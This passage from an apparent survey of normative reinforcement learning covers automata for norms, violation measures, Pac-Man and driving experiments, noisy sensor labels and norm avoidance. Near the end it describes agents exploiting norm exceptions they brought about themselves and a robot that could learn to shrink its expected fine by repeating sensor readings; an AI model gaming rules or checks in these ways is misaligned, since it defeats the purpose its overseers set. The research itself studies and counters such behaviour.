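Leaving out steps can excuse an action the agent took, but it can't add a missing one. If the tool store has burned down, for example, and the norm is ◇return without a deadline, the run contains no return whichever steps one removes. The automaton never reaches an accepting state, even with suspensions, so the product has no accepting component and the original breakdown recurs. The norm with a deadline escapes this problem only because one can leave out the step at which the workshop closes. Reyes Castro and colleagues avoid it by considering only safety rules and assuming that an empty run satisfies all of them.

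One remedy is to measure how close the agent came. In 2015, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, did this for tasks that an agent can complete in finite time. They give each automaton state q a distance d(q) from acceptance. It is 0 for accepting states and equals the number of automaton states if acceptance has become impossible. For any other state, it is the smallest value of

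d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′)

over the possible next states q′, where n(q, q′) is the number of labels that lead from q to q′. A transition with many labels counts as a short one, on the assumption that it is easier to bring about. The agent makes progress when a transition reduces the distance and can't be undone.

One algorithm first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises expected progress, and finally minimises expected cost, such as travel time. In one example, a robot has to visit three rooms in an office without blocking a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9, so the robot can complete the task with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If it finds a door closed, the probability of success drops to zero, but it goes on to the nearest remaining room because this still counts as progress. It also detours around a corridor where it would have a 20 percent chance of ending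 up at the fire exit. A run takes 11.8 minutes on average. Successful runs average 13.8 minutes and failed runs 6.42, because the robot has fewer rooms to visit when doors are closed.

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska object in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* that distance from acceptance is a suitable measure only for tasks of the form "visit these places in any order". In their example, a household robot has to carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or passing through the bedroom. The automaton moves to the same failed state whether the robot enters the bedroom or drops the dishes, so the distance is the same for a minor breach and a serious one.

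One approach lets the user assign a penalty to each substitution. For example, treating the bedroom as if it were the common room has a penalty of 1, treating another room as if it were the kitchen has a penalty of 10, and breaking the dishes has a prohibitively large penalty. The direct route has no penalty but succeeds only with probability 0.6, because an object partly blocks the door. The route through the bedroom always succeeds and has a penalty of 1. Staying in the common room is also safe but has a penalty of 10. The algorithm computes all the best trade-offs between the probability of success and the expected penalty, and the user picks one. This method is useful even when satisfying all the norms is possible but unlikely.

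Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, use similar penalties for large environments in which every move succeeds. In their example, a robot has to buy bread and ice cream at a supermarket. If that is impossible, it may get the bread at a bakery, with a penalty of 5, or the ice cream at a nearby shop, with a penalty of 7, or leave out the ice cream, with a penalty of 12. The planner adds the penalties to the length of the route. If penalties and route length count equally and the supermarket is out of reach, the robot gets the ice cream from the shop only if this lengthens its route by less than 5. The penalties therefore have to reflect how far the user wants the robot to walk, as well as how much each item matters.

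### Learning to violate as little as possible

All these methods require a known model of the environment, but Cai and colleagues developed a version for an agent that learns by trial and error. Besides its ordinary action, the agent chooses which label the automaton should read, even if that label is false. It receives a penalty for the difference, measured as the number of propositions it would have to change to make the automaton's transition legitimate.

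Suppose a robot must repeatedly visit regions a and b, but obstacles surround b, so the ordinary product has no accepting component. In the relaxed product, the robot can visit a, use the label b without visiting b for a penalty of 1, and repeat. Cai and colleagues prove that the relaxed product always has an accepting component. They combine a reward for accepting states with a penalty for false labels, so that the best policy first ensures acceptance and then reduces the penalty for violations. If the norm is feasible, an agent that incurs no penalty has satisfied it exactly.

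Pretending solves the problem of omissions, since the agent can accept a penalty for acting as if a visit had happened. But the distance between labels gives every proposition the same weight. With the vacuum robot's norms, pretending that the floor is clean and pretending that nobody is injured would each change one proposition, so a designer would have to add weights to penalize them differently.

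Training a neural network this way is harder. In *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody had shown how to guarantee minimal violation when an agent learns about acceptance and violation as separate objectives. An agent in a cluttered environment may also never reach the regions that give a reward. They therefore first compute the path through the map that violates the specification least, then train the agent to follow it from one waypoint to the next. The agent does not need to know how its body responds to commands, and they demonstrated the method on a simulated car and a quadrotor drone. But the method needs a map, because the minimal violation comes from the path planner.

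The weights can also be learned from data. Kasenberg describes an algorithm that takes observations of how people behave when norms conflict and searches for the weights under which the best policy would resemble their behaviour. The designer no longer has to guess the weights, but has to assume that the people observed weighed the norms well.

### Ranking outcomes instead of pricing steps

A designer may find it easier to rank outcomes than to assign a numerical penalty to each step. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, add two connectives to LTLf for expressing such rankings. An ordered disjunction means "this if possible, otherwise that". A prioritised conjunction joins two such preferences and makes one more important. Each trace has a rank k, where 1 is best, and a dissatisfaction score of k/(n + 1), where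 n is the number of acceptable outcomes. A trace that satisfies none of the alternatives scores 1. The agent minimises the expected score.

For "return three tools, otherwise two, otherwise one", the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with 1 for returning nothing, and lower is better. The sizes of these scores affect the robot's choice when outcomes are uncertain. If it can either return two tools for certain or try for all three and return nothing if it fails, it will try for three when its chance of success is above two thirds. The designer only ranked the outcomes, but the scores make every step in the ranking equally large.

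The prioritised conjunction is similarly strict for single traces but not for plans with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the robot should return the drill today or otherwise tomorrow and, less importantly, the saw today or otherwise tomorrow. Returning both today scores 0.2, delaying only the saw scores 0.4, delaying only the drill scores 0.6 and delaying both scores 0.8, where lower is better. One plan is certain to return the drill today and the saw tomorrow, for a score of 0.4. Another returns both today with probability 0.9 and otherwise delays only the drill, for an expected score of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. The robot chooses the second plan, risking the more important preference for the sake of the less important one. A lexicographic order over policies would rule this out.

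The ranking also has to cover every pair of outcomes that satisfy the formula. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) drops this requirement. It replaces the automaton's accepting states with a partial ranking of its states, so a designer can leave open whether a missing drill is worse than a missing saw.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) counts weighted violations but judges each decision by the worst case that the agent's beliefs allow, rather than by expected value. In one example, an agent believes that it ought to move right, and failing to do so is a violation of weight 1. If a certain fact c is true, moving right leads to a violation of weight 2. The agent doesn't know whether c is true, so it stays put. An agent that minimised the expected weight of its violations would move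 right if it considered c less than 50 percent likely. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a near certainty.

### One evening, four measures

These methods rely on different measures of how badly an agent has done. To compare them, suppose the workshop lends out more than one tool and the robot has four hours left before closing. It owes four items:

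- a drill and a saw, which take two hours each to return
- a ladder, which takes four hours and is in the loading bay, where the doors are locked from closing until 12 hours later
- a socket set with four missing pieces, which takes one hour per piece to complete and another hour to hand in.

The robot can't return all four items before closing by itself, but it can wait for a colleague who drops by one evening in a hundred and would return them all in time. After closing, the robot carries on with whatever is left, starting with the quickest item. Progress is the number of completed stages out of eight: one each for the drill, the saw and the ladder, and five for the socket set.

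| Plan until closing | Probability of full satisfaction | Items late | Total hours overdue | Stages completed by closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the drill and the saw | 0 | **2** | 21 | 2 |
| Return the ladder | 0 | 3 | **15** | 1 |
| Find the four missing pieces | 0 | 4 | 25 | **4** |
| Wait for the colleague | **1%** | 3.96 | 30.7 | 0.08 |

Each measure favours a different plan (the best value in each column is in bold, and the last row gives averages).

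A robot that maximises the probability of full satisfaction waits for the colleague, and on 99 evenings out of 100 it returns nothing on time. The measure gives no weight to what happens on the evenings when the robot fails. The ordering proposed by Lacerda et al. leads to the same choice, because it compares progress only among policies with the same probability of success. Without the colleague, every plan has zero probability of full satisfaction, and a robot using their ordering would look for the missing pieces.

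Counting violations favours returning the drill and the saw. The count is the same whether the other items come back an hour after closing or never. It does depend on how the designer divides up the norms. If a single norm covers all four items, every plan that leaves something out has exactly one violation.

Minimising the time in violation favours the ladder, which would otherwise be 16 hours late. This plan leaves three borrowers' items missing at closing, which is the wrong result if the deadline itself matters, for example because the tools go out on a lorry at that moment. A method based on leaving out steps does not automatically measure time in violation. If each item has its own deadline norm, leaving out one step excuses a late return however late it is, so the total penalty, before discounting, equals the number of late items. To penalise every overdue hour, the designer needs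 a different norm, such as "no item is ever missing while the workshop is closed".

Finding the missing pieces scores higher on the progress measure because it completes half of the stages, even though the robot has returned nothing. The measure does not account for whether unfinished work is useful. This did no harm in the office example, because each room the robot checked was worth something by itself.

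Weights could correct some of these results, for example by making the saw count for more when somebody urgently needs it. But none of the four measures depends on how the robot came to owe more than it could return. A robot that recklessly borrowed four items scores the same from this point on as one delayed by a blocked corridor. An agent that plans from the morning on can foresee the shortfall and borrow less, but it will do so only if the expected penalty for violations exceeds the reward from the extra tools.

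## How well do trained agents comply in larger environments?

The workshop, the merchant's map and the vacuum robot's home have few enough states for an agent to keep a separate value estimate for each, but Pac-Man has too many. In the small maze that Neufeld and colleagues used in 2026, there are up to 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) combinations of eaten and remaining food pellets, even without counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. An agent in such an environment needs a neural network to estimate the value of states it has never visited from similar states it has visited.

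### Feeding the automaton to a neural network

Neufeld and colleagues encode the automaton states for the network with one input per state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. For the borrowed tool, the three inputs would be (1, 0, 0) while nothing is owed and (0, 1, 0) while the robot owes the tool. In Pac-Man, the network also receives 83 numbers that describe the game, such as the locations of the ghosts and the nearest food.

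Ten norms with three-state automata make a table 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times larger but add only 30 inputs to a network. The agent still faces just as many situations, so the network helps only to the extent that what it learns in one situation carries over to others.

In a second version, the agent sees the screen instead of the 83 numbers. The software converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to a third of its height and width, and stacks two consecutive images to show movement. Convolutional layers detect local visual patterns in the images, and the network combines these patterns with the automaton inputs before its final layers. The network therefore has to recognise ghosts from the images, but it doesn't have to remember whether a norm is in force. The labels still come from the game software.

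Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts action probabilities directly and limits the size of each adjustment. Both kinds of agent receive a single reward, their game points minus the norm weights for any violations. Unlike Neufeld and colleagues' ordered bolts, these agents have no separate Q-function for each norm, because standard deep-learning libraries don't support several objectives.

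### Searching for the weights

The exact method for computing weights has to go through every state, which is impossible with quadrillions of them. Neufeld and colleagues therefore try out weights, train agents with them, and score the resulting behaviour by

ζ = (average score ÷ highest possible score) + b^w(1) × C₁ + … + b^w(N) × C_N.

Cᵢ measures compliance with norm i. It is 1 if the agent never violates the norm and 0 if the agent violates it as often as possible. More important norms have a higher rank w(i), and two norms can share a rank. The designer chooses the base b, which must be at least 1. The base affects only which trained policy counts as best, not the agent's reward.

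Suppose norm H has rank 2 and norm V has rank 1, each norm can be broken at most once per game, and three policies earn 70 percent of the highest possible score.

| Policy | Games with H broken | Games with V broken | ζ for b = 1 | ζ for b = 10 | ζ for b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about H | 2% | 60% | 2.08 | 102.7 | **400.7** |
| Balanced | 5% | 10% | 2.55 | **104.7** | 398.7 |
| Cautious about V | 14% | 0% | **2.56** | 96.7 | 364.7 |

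When b = 1, the two norms and the score count equally. With a larger b, one percentage point of compliance with H counts as much as b percentage points of compliance with V. The balanced policy is best when b is between 1.1 and 16.7. Above 16.7, the best policy is the one that breaks H least often, as it would be under a strict ranking.

Softening the ranking allows the self-driving car to leave the garage, but a small b can make it drive recklessly. Suppose avoiding collisions is the only norm, with rank 1, and a completed trip earns the highest possible score while staying parked earns nothing. With b = 10, driving scores higher than parking whenever the risk of a collision is below 10 percent. To limit the risk to one in a million, the designer would need b = 1,000,000.

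Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10 and ran 100 trials for each set of norms, with weights between 50 and 5,000. A standard optimisation program proposed new weights based on earlier results. Each trial trained five policies and tested each for 1,000 games. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trained every policy for that long would take about 2,500 core-hours, which can be split across many cores.

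The search isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, and it isn't designed to find the smallest ones that work. For a ban on eating ghosts, it returned a weight of 1,637, although a ghost is worth only 200 points. On the merchant's map, its weights differed from the exact method's but produced the same policy.

### The Pac-Man experiments

The maze measures 5 × 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points per food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, it loses 500 points and the game ends. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795, which includes eating four ghosts.

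Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms into six sets:

- *vegan*: do not eat ghosts
- a permission to eat the blue ghost, which turns the vegan norm into a "vegetarian" one
- *hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100
- *penalty*: after eating a ghost, give up a turn by stopping.

Only *hungry* requires memory, and its automaton just needs to track whether Pac-Man still has to eat a ghost. The other norms concern single steps, so an ordinary reward function could enforce them. *Hungry* takes priority over *vegan* when both apply.

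For the final test, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 policies for each combination of norms and algorithm, and each policy played 10,000 games. The table shows averages per game.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | *Hungry* violations | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 (orange only: 1.85) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 (orange only: 1.82) | 85% | 1,498 |
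| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
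| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The trained agent rarely broke the vegan norm, which forbids eating ghosts, when it was the only norm imposed. With DQN, Pac-Man went from eating 3.71 ghosts per game to eating one about every 112 games. Its score fell by 621 points, less than the 740 points those ghosts would have earned, partly because it won more games. Without eating ghosts, it could have scored at most 995.

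Trained agents can also avoid actions that a norm permits. The vegetarian norm allows eating blue ghosts, but the PPO agents ate only 0.73 per game under this norm, down from 1.82 without norms. The DQN agents ate 1.90 under the same norm. Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO had more difficulty using the provided features to tell the ghosts apart. Counting only violations would rank the PPO agents higher, even though they scored about 250 fewer points per game than the DQN agents.

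The norms *hungry* and *vegan* conflict, and since *hungry* ranks higher, the best policy eats exactly one ghost per game. The PPO agent came close, but it ate more than one ghost in 5.6 percent of games and missed the *hungry* deadline in about 4 percent.

DQN failed, breaking the *hungry* norm in 41 percent of games and eating a ghost in at most 9 percent. In at least half of the games it did neither, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. Pac-Man avoided a violation in those games because the deadline never arrived, like the workshop robot that drains its battery before closing. Counting only violations would therefore make the DQN agents look better than they were.

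DQN's weaker results may be partly due to the weights, which Neufeld and colleagues had searched for with PPO and then reused for DQN. But DQN had also done much worse than PPO in earlier trials with weights set by hand. With the *penalty* norm added and weights from a separate search, DQN won 77 percent of its games and nearly always ate a ghost in time. Its agents never broke the *penalty* norm, and the PPO agents broke it in only about 3 games in 1,000.

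*Hungry* and the vegetarian norm are compatible, because Pac-Man can eat the blue ghost. Neufeld and colleagues used this pair to study the effect of b. They could rescore the policies from the search for any b without retraining. With a larger b, the selected policies broke *hungry* slightly less often but ate far more orange ghosts. The game score also rose, because each additional ghost brought 200 points.

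Results for the same pair of norms also suggest that the search is unreliable. With the weights in the table, DQN broke *hungry* 0.17 times and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. An alternative set of weights reduced these numbers to 0.08 and 0.05 and lowered the score by about 40 points. The alternative is clearly better by the search's own measure, with b = 10. Averages over five policies per trial may be too noisy to identify the best weights.

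### Learning from images

The agents that learned from the screen used DQN. Under the vegan norm, they ate 0.0009 ghosts per game and scored 837. Under the vegetarian norm, they ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, twice as many as the DQN agents with ready-made features, because scared ghosts turn very pale shades of orange or blue that are hard to tell apart.

With *hungry* alone, the trained policies missed the deadline in 14 percent of games and won 65 percent. The best policy missed it in 7 percent and won 86 percent. So a network can learn a norm with a deadline from images, but the results vary in quality between training runs.

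When *hungry* conflicted with the ban on eating ghosts, agents trained on images did not learn good policies. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the penalties. Pac-Man is penalized as soon as it eats a ghost, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100. The agent learns from the immediate penalty to leave ghosts alone, but to learn from the later one, it has to connect that penalty with a ghost it passed up earlier.

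This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The delay can be short, since a dozen pellets are enough to pass 100 points. The penalty came just as late when *hungry* was the only norm, yet the agents learned to follow it. DQN also failed on this conflict when it had the ready-made features, so the algorithm may have contributed.

Neufeld and colleagues suggest reward shaping as a remedy, but expect that it would need substantial changes to work for norms. Automatic shaping for reward machines does not help when a machine contains only penalties, as the borrowed tool showed. A designer could instead shape the reward by hand, penalizing Pac-Man at the start and reversing the penalty when it eats its first ghost. Pac-Man would then receive the reward for complying with *hungry* at the same moment as the penalty for breaking the vegan norm.

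### Planning around violations instead

A designer can also leave the trained agent as it is and correct its actions while it runs. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a policy fix. Their method uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them. At each step, the solver searches for a short plan that keeps violations low even if the environment behaves in the worst possible way. Among equally good plans, it picks the one closest to what the agent learned to do.

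Adam and Eiter designed policy fixes for norms that emerge after training. For example, a self-driving car may follow every traffic rule and still overtake cyclists at an unsettling speed. A policy fix can correct this at once and keep the car in service while a new policy is trained. The programmer must supply the norms and a model of how the environment can change.

In a Pac-Man maze of 28 × 27 cells with four ghosts, an agent without norms ate 2.28 ghosts per game. With six-step plans, this number fell to 0.03, and the share of games won rose from 81 to 88 percent. With one-step plans, the agent ate 0.09 ghosts per game but won only 78 percent of games. Computing a plan took at most 54 milliseconds on average in every configuration.

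Looking further ahead takes a lot of computing time when many things can move. In another game, an agent had to cross a grid of 100 × 100 cells without trampling plants or frogs. It killed 6.8 of them on average without corrections, 3.3 with one-step plans and 1.5 with six-step plans. The time per step rose from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. When the planner considered a larger area around the agent, six-step plans took 6.5 seconds and did no better.

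Adam and Eiter also tried a task outside games, on a simulated network router that stores recently requested content. The router must not keep news for more than 10 time steps, and it must keep government content for at least 20. Whether it may delete an item therefore depends on when the item arrived. In the scenario with the most violations, policy fixes reduced them from 2,352 to 128 for news and from 99 to none for government content, while the number of requests the router could answer from storage fell from 10 to 7. In another scenario, 88 of 95 violations for government content remained because the router could not hold all of that content.

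Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, built policy fixes into the training of neural networks. Neufeld and colleagues compared their own Pac-Man results with figures from that paper:

| Method | What the designer must supply | Vegan: ghosts eaten | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: forbidden ghosts eaten | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | labels and violation formulas | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
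| Restraining bolt, PPO | labels and violation formulas | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | model of the environment, norms as logical rules | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | model of the environment, norms as logical rules | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

Restraining bolts did best on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norm, OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than DQN and a higher score than PPO, so neither approach is clearly better. The bolts used more training steps, but planning makes each step slower. The comparison leaves out *hungry*, the only norm that requires memory, because both planning methods handle only norms that the agent can comply with or break at each moment.

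The choice depends mostly on whether the designer can describe how the environment behaves. With such a description, the designer can add a norm to a trained agent in the time it takes to write the rules. A restraining bolt doesn't require one, but the designer has to retrain the agent and probably search for new weights.

### Driving on a simulated highway

Researchers in this field mention driving more often than any other application. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a car in the CARLA driving simulator with a reward machine that has four states. The states track whether the car is staying in its lane or changing lanes, and whether it is a safe distance from other cars. A distance is safe if the car behind can still avoid a collision when the one in front brakes as hard as possible. In the two safe states, the reward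 is the car's speed divided by its desired speed, and in the other two it is zero. The car therefore earns a reward only when it is moving and keeping a safe distance.

A safety filter supplements the reward machine. One network chooses among four actions: faster, slower, same speed, or change lanes. If a table of safety rules excludes its choice, a second network picks from the other three actions, and if the table excludes that choice too, a third picks from the remaining two. Covering every case takes 11 networks. The filter also works during training. Yan and colleagues report the number of training collisions for six scenarios, and it was zero in all of them.

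| Scenario | Episodes without a collision | The same for an ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, normal traffic | 100% | 8.6% |
| Two lanes, other cars cut in | 92.9% | 5.0% |
| Leaving the highway, normal traffic | 100% | 62.1% |
| Leaving the highway, other cars cut in | 92.7% | 27.5% |

On a three-lane road, the car had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4 percent of episodes when other cars cut in. It also missed its exit in about one attempt in five, even in normal traffic, though the next best method missed it half the time.

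The reward machine contributed little to these results. Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time in the two-lane scenario where other cars cut in. Removing the reward machine lowered the share of episodes without a collision from 92.9 to 87.1 percent, while removing the extra networks lowered it to 38.8 percent. The machine needs almost no memory, because its state depends on the current distances and the car's position and target lane. The network already receives all of these, so an ordinary reward function could have given the same rewards. The study is therefore better evidence for safety filters than for history-dependent rewards.

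The driving was also easier than on a real highway. The car's top speed was 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), and the surrounding traffic started at 5 to 6 metres per second. The simulator supplied the exact positions of all vehicles, so the car never had to detect them. Each episode lasted at most 40 seconds. The test in normal three-lane traffic had 1,000 episodes, which comes to less than 300 kilometres at the car's average speed.

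### Untested conditions

The Pac-Man agents never had more than three norms to follow, either two obligations and one permission or three obligations, while traffic law contains dozens of rules. Neufeld and colleagues expect their search to work with more norms after a modest increase in the number of trials. But they tested it with at most one norm that needs a memory, so these results don't show how a network would handle several overlapping deadlines.

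Reliable labels may be harder to obtain than more computing time. Suppose an image recogniser wrongly detects an eaten ghost in one step out of 1,000. In a game of 200 steps, the agent would receive 0.2 undeserved penalties on average, more than 20 times the number of ghosts that the vegan DQN agents ate. Neufeld and colleagues expect such errors to slow training and lead to worse policies.

The Pac-Man results also cover only agents that had finished training. Those agents practised for up to 20 million steps and learned about each penalty by incurring it, which does no harm in a game. A robot in a workshop or hospital would have to learn in a simulator first, or with a filter like the one used on the highway. That filter would also need a memory to apply norms that depend on past events.

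## Does satisfying the automaton mean obeying the norm?

In the Pac-Man experiments, the labels came from the game software, which records every eaten ghost correctly. In a workshop or a hospital, they would come from cameras and other sensors, which make mistakes. Even with perfect labels, an agent may find a way around the norm, or the designer's formula may not match the norm. The automaton can then miss a breach or penalize an agent that did nothing wrong.

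### One wrong label

Suppose a camera above the tool rack supplies the label *return*. The robot hangs the tool back up at hour six, but the camera does not detect the return.

| Hour | Action | Label from the camera and clock | What the robot really owes | Automaton state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | borrow | *borrow* | the tool | tool owed |
| 3–5 | trip to the workbench and back | none | the tool | tool owed |
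| 6 | return | none (should be *return*) | nothing | tool owed |
| 7 | go to charging room | none | nothing | tool owed |
| 8 | wait | *closing* | nothing | violated (−10) |

The robot has obeyed the norm and still loses 10. The opposite error hides a breach. If the robot keeps the tool and the camera misidentifies a similar tool as that one at hour four, the automaton moves to *nothing owed* and the robot is not penalized at closing.

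For a norm without memory, such as the ban on welding in the paint room, a wrong label affects only one step. For the norm on returning a borrowed tool, the error stays in the automaton until a later label corrects it. Suppose the camera reports a false return in 1 percent of hours. The probability that a false report clears an obligation lasting from hour three to hour seven is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. For an obligation lasting 30 hours, the probability is 26 percent.

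Errors also weaken the incentive to comply. If the fine is 10 and the camera misses one return in five, a robot that returns the tool still loses 2 on average, so returning it saves only 8. A job worth 9 would then be enough to make the robot keep the tool.

### Tracking probabilities instead of a single state

The agent can allow for sensor errors by keeping a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state. Parac and colleagues update this belief in two steps. They first use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the event happened, given the sensor reading. They then use the machine's transition table to determine how much probability moves from one state to another.

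The first step matters because most detections of a rare event can be false alarms even with a good sensor. In one of their examples, 2 of the 108 cells in an office have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time whether or not there is a machine. A correct detection has probability 0.99 × 2/108 = 0.0183 and a false alarm 0.01 × 106/108 = 0.0098, so the probability that a positive reading is correct is only 0.65.

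Suppose a return that the camera reports at hour six is also real with probability 0.65, and the robot has no other way to tell whether it still has the tool. Its belief is 0.65 for *nothing owed* and 0.35 for *tool owed*. At hour seven it is in the tool store and can either do a job worth 2 or perform "return" again, which would ensure that nothing is owed. The job's expected fine of 3.5 exceeds its value, so the robot chooses "return". A robot that assumed the more likely state would take the job and break the norm on about a third of such days.

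Parac and colleagues gave this belief to a neural network along with the agent's observations, and inferred the reward machine from the same unreliable labels. They compared the method with one that infers a reward machine but ignores noise, and with a recurrent network, which must learn what to remember. In the main tests, they added noise only to the sensors for the first required events, whose detections were right 100, 90 or 80 percent of the time.

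| Task | With a belief over machine states | Ignoring noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee to the office | solved at all levels | good only without noise | never reliable |
| Bring coffee and mail | solved at all levels | good only without noise | failed |
| Visit four places in order | solved at 100 and 90 percent, worse at 80 | good only without noise | failed |
| Touch three moving balls in order | solved at all levels | good only without noise | much slower |
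| Touch four moving balls in order | solved at all levels | failed even without noise | failed |

With 80 percent sensors, the agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, worse with four and very badly with five, because the learner rarely saw a successful run without a labelling error. Parac and colleagues also tried more realistic sensors, using simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The sensors' average accuracy ranged from 0.59 for decorations the agent must not step on to 0.95 for mail. Neither the inferred machine nor a correct hand-written one led to the best possible performance with these sensors.

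A simpler remedy is to treat an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. With sensors that were 80 percent accurate, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event and the agent learned nothing. Using a belief requires no threshold, but it requires realistic estimates of the sensors' error rates.

The results are encouraging for tasks but harder to apply to norms, partly because Parac and colleagues assume that the agent learns for certain at the end of each episode whether it succeeded, for example because a person checks. In the workshop, a storekeeper could check by counting the tools at closing. But there may be nobody who knows whether an agent has broken a norm against reading confidential files.

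The update also treats repeated readings as independent evidence. In the coffee example, an agent that stays where it is and gets the same reading three times raises its belief that it has the coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments. But if the workshop charged the robot its expected fine, waiting in front of the rack would reduce the fine from 3.5 to 1.2 and then 0.4, so the robot could learn to clear its debt by waiting there. An earlier method uses a recurrent network to correct for repeated readings, but it needs correct labels during training.

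When all the sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, agents with an inferred machine did better than agents with the correct one. With the correct machine, small false-alarm probabilities added up until the episode ended too early, while with the inferred machine they built up more slowly. This helped in the coffee task, but a designer who replaced the correct machine for a norm in the same way would be changing the norm to suit the sensors.

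### Getting around the norm

In norm avoidance, an agent follows the wording of a norm but gets around its purpose. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* introduces the idea with the example of dog adoptions, which rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. The agent typically brings about an exception and then uses it. Suppose Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earns points, it does best by seeking out orange ones.

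The thesis distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. An agent that avoids a norm completes its task, but not in the way the designer intended.

In the thesis, a norm is "defeated" when an exception applies. An agent that then does what the norm would otherwise forbid is non-compliant, but it has not committed a violation, and an automaton for a formula that includes the exception records nothing. The thesis calls such an act norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. It recognises two:

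- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying.
- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing another goal in full compliance, and every compliant way to reach that goal would have defeated it.

Read literally, the definition requires both excuses at once, but the test cases in the thesis accept either.

To find out who defeated the norm, the agent learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each norm's defeat later. The agent counts as responsible if it chooses an action when another would have made defeat less likely. The software records this for the rest of the run. For example, a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late is responsible for its lateness if it could have left on time but chose to wait.

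The thesis builds three methods on this test, each of which orders its objectives lexicographically. "Lex" first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward. "Lex-C" adds two objectives just before reward, first reaching as many goals as possible and then minimising all remaining non-compliance. "Lex-O" uses the same order as Lex-C but also allows for the second excuse. The thesis compares all three with an agent that only maximises reward.

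| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked; it is blocked and there is no detour | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but with a longer detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A household may buy from the national grid only after taking less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | take the optimal amount and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
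| The same, but taking less lets it share energy with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but waiting at a busy stop serves more passengers, which is a separate goal | wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O is right in all six cases, but the cases cover exactly the combinations of circumstances that the definition distinguishes. Each has only a few states, and all actions are deterministic. The results therefore show that Lex-O implements the definition, but give little evidence of how well it would recognise avoidance in a realistic environment. The correct answer in the fourth case is also debatable, and the thesis suggests Lex-C for anyone who thinks the household should not buy energy in that case.

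The test of responsibility could be too strict in a random environment. Lowering a ramp for a passenger in a wheelchair makes a delay slightly more likely, so the tram would count as responsible for being late unless the designer had listed serving that passenger as a goal. The thesis suggests a margin of tolerance for such environments, but the designer would have to choose that margin too.

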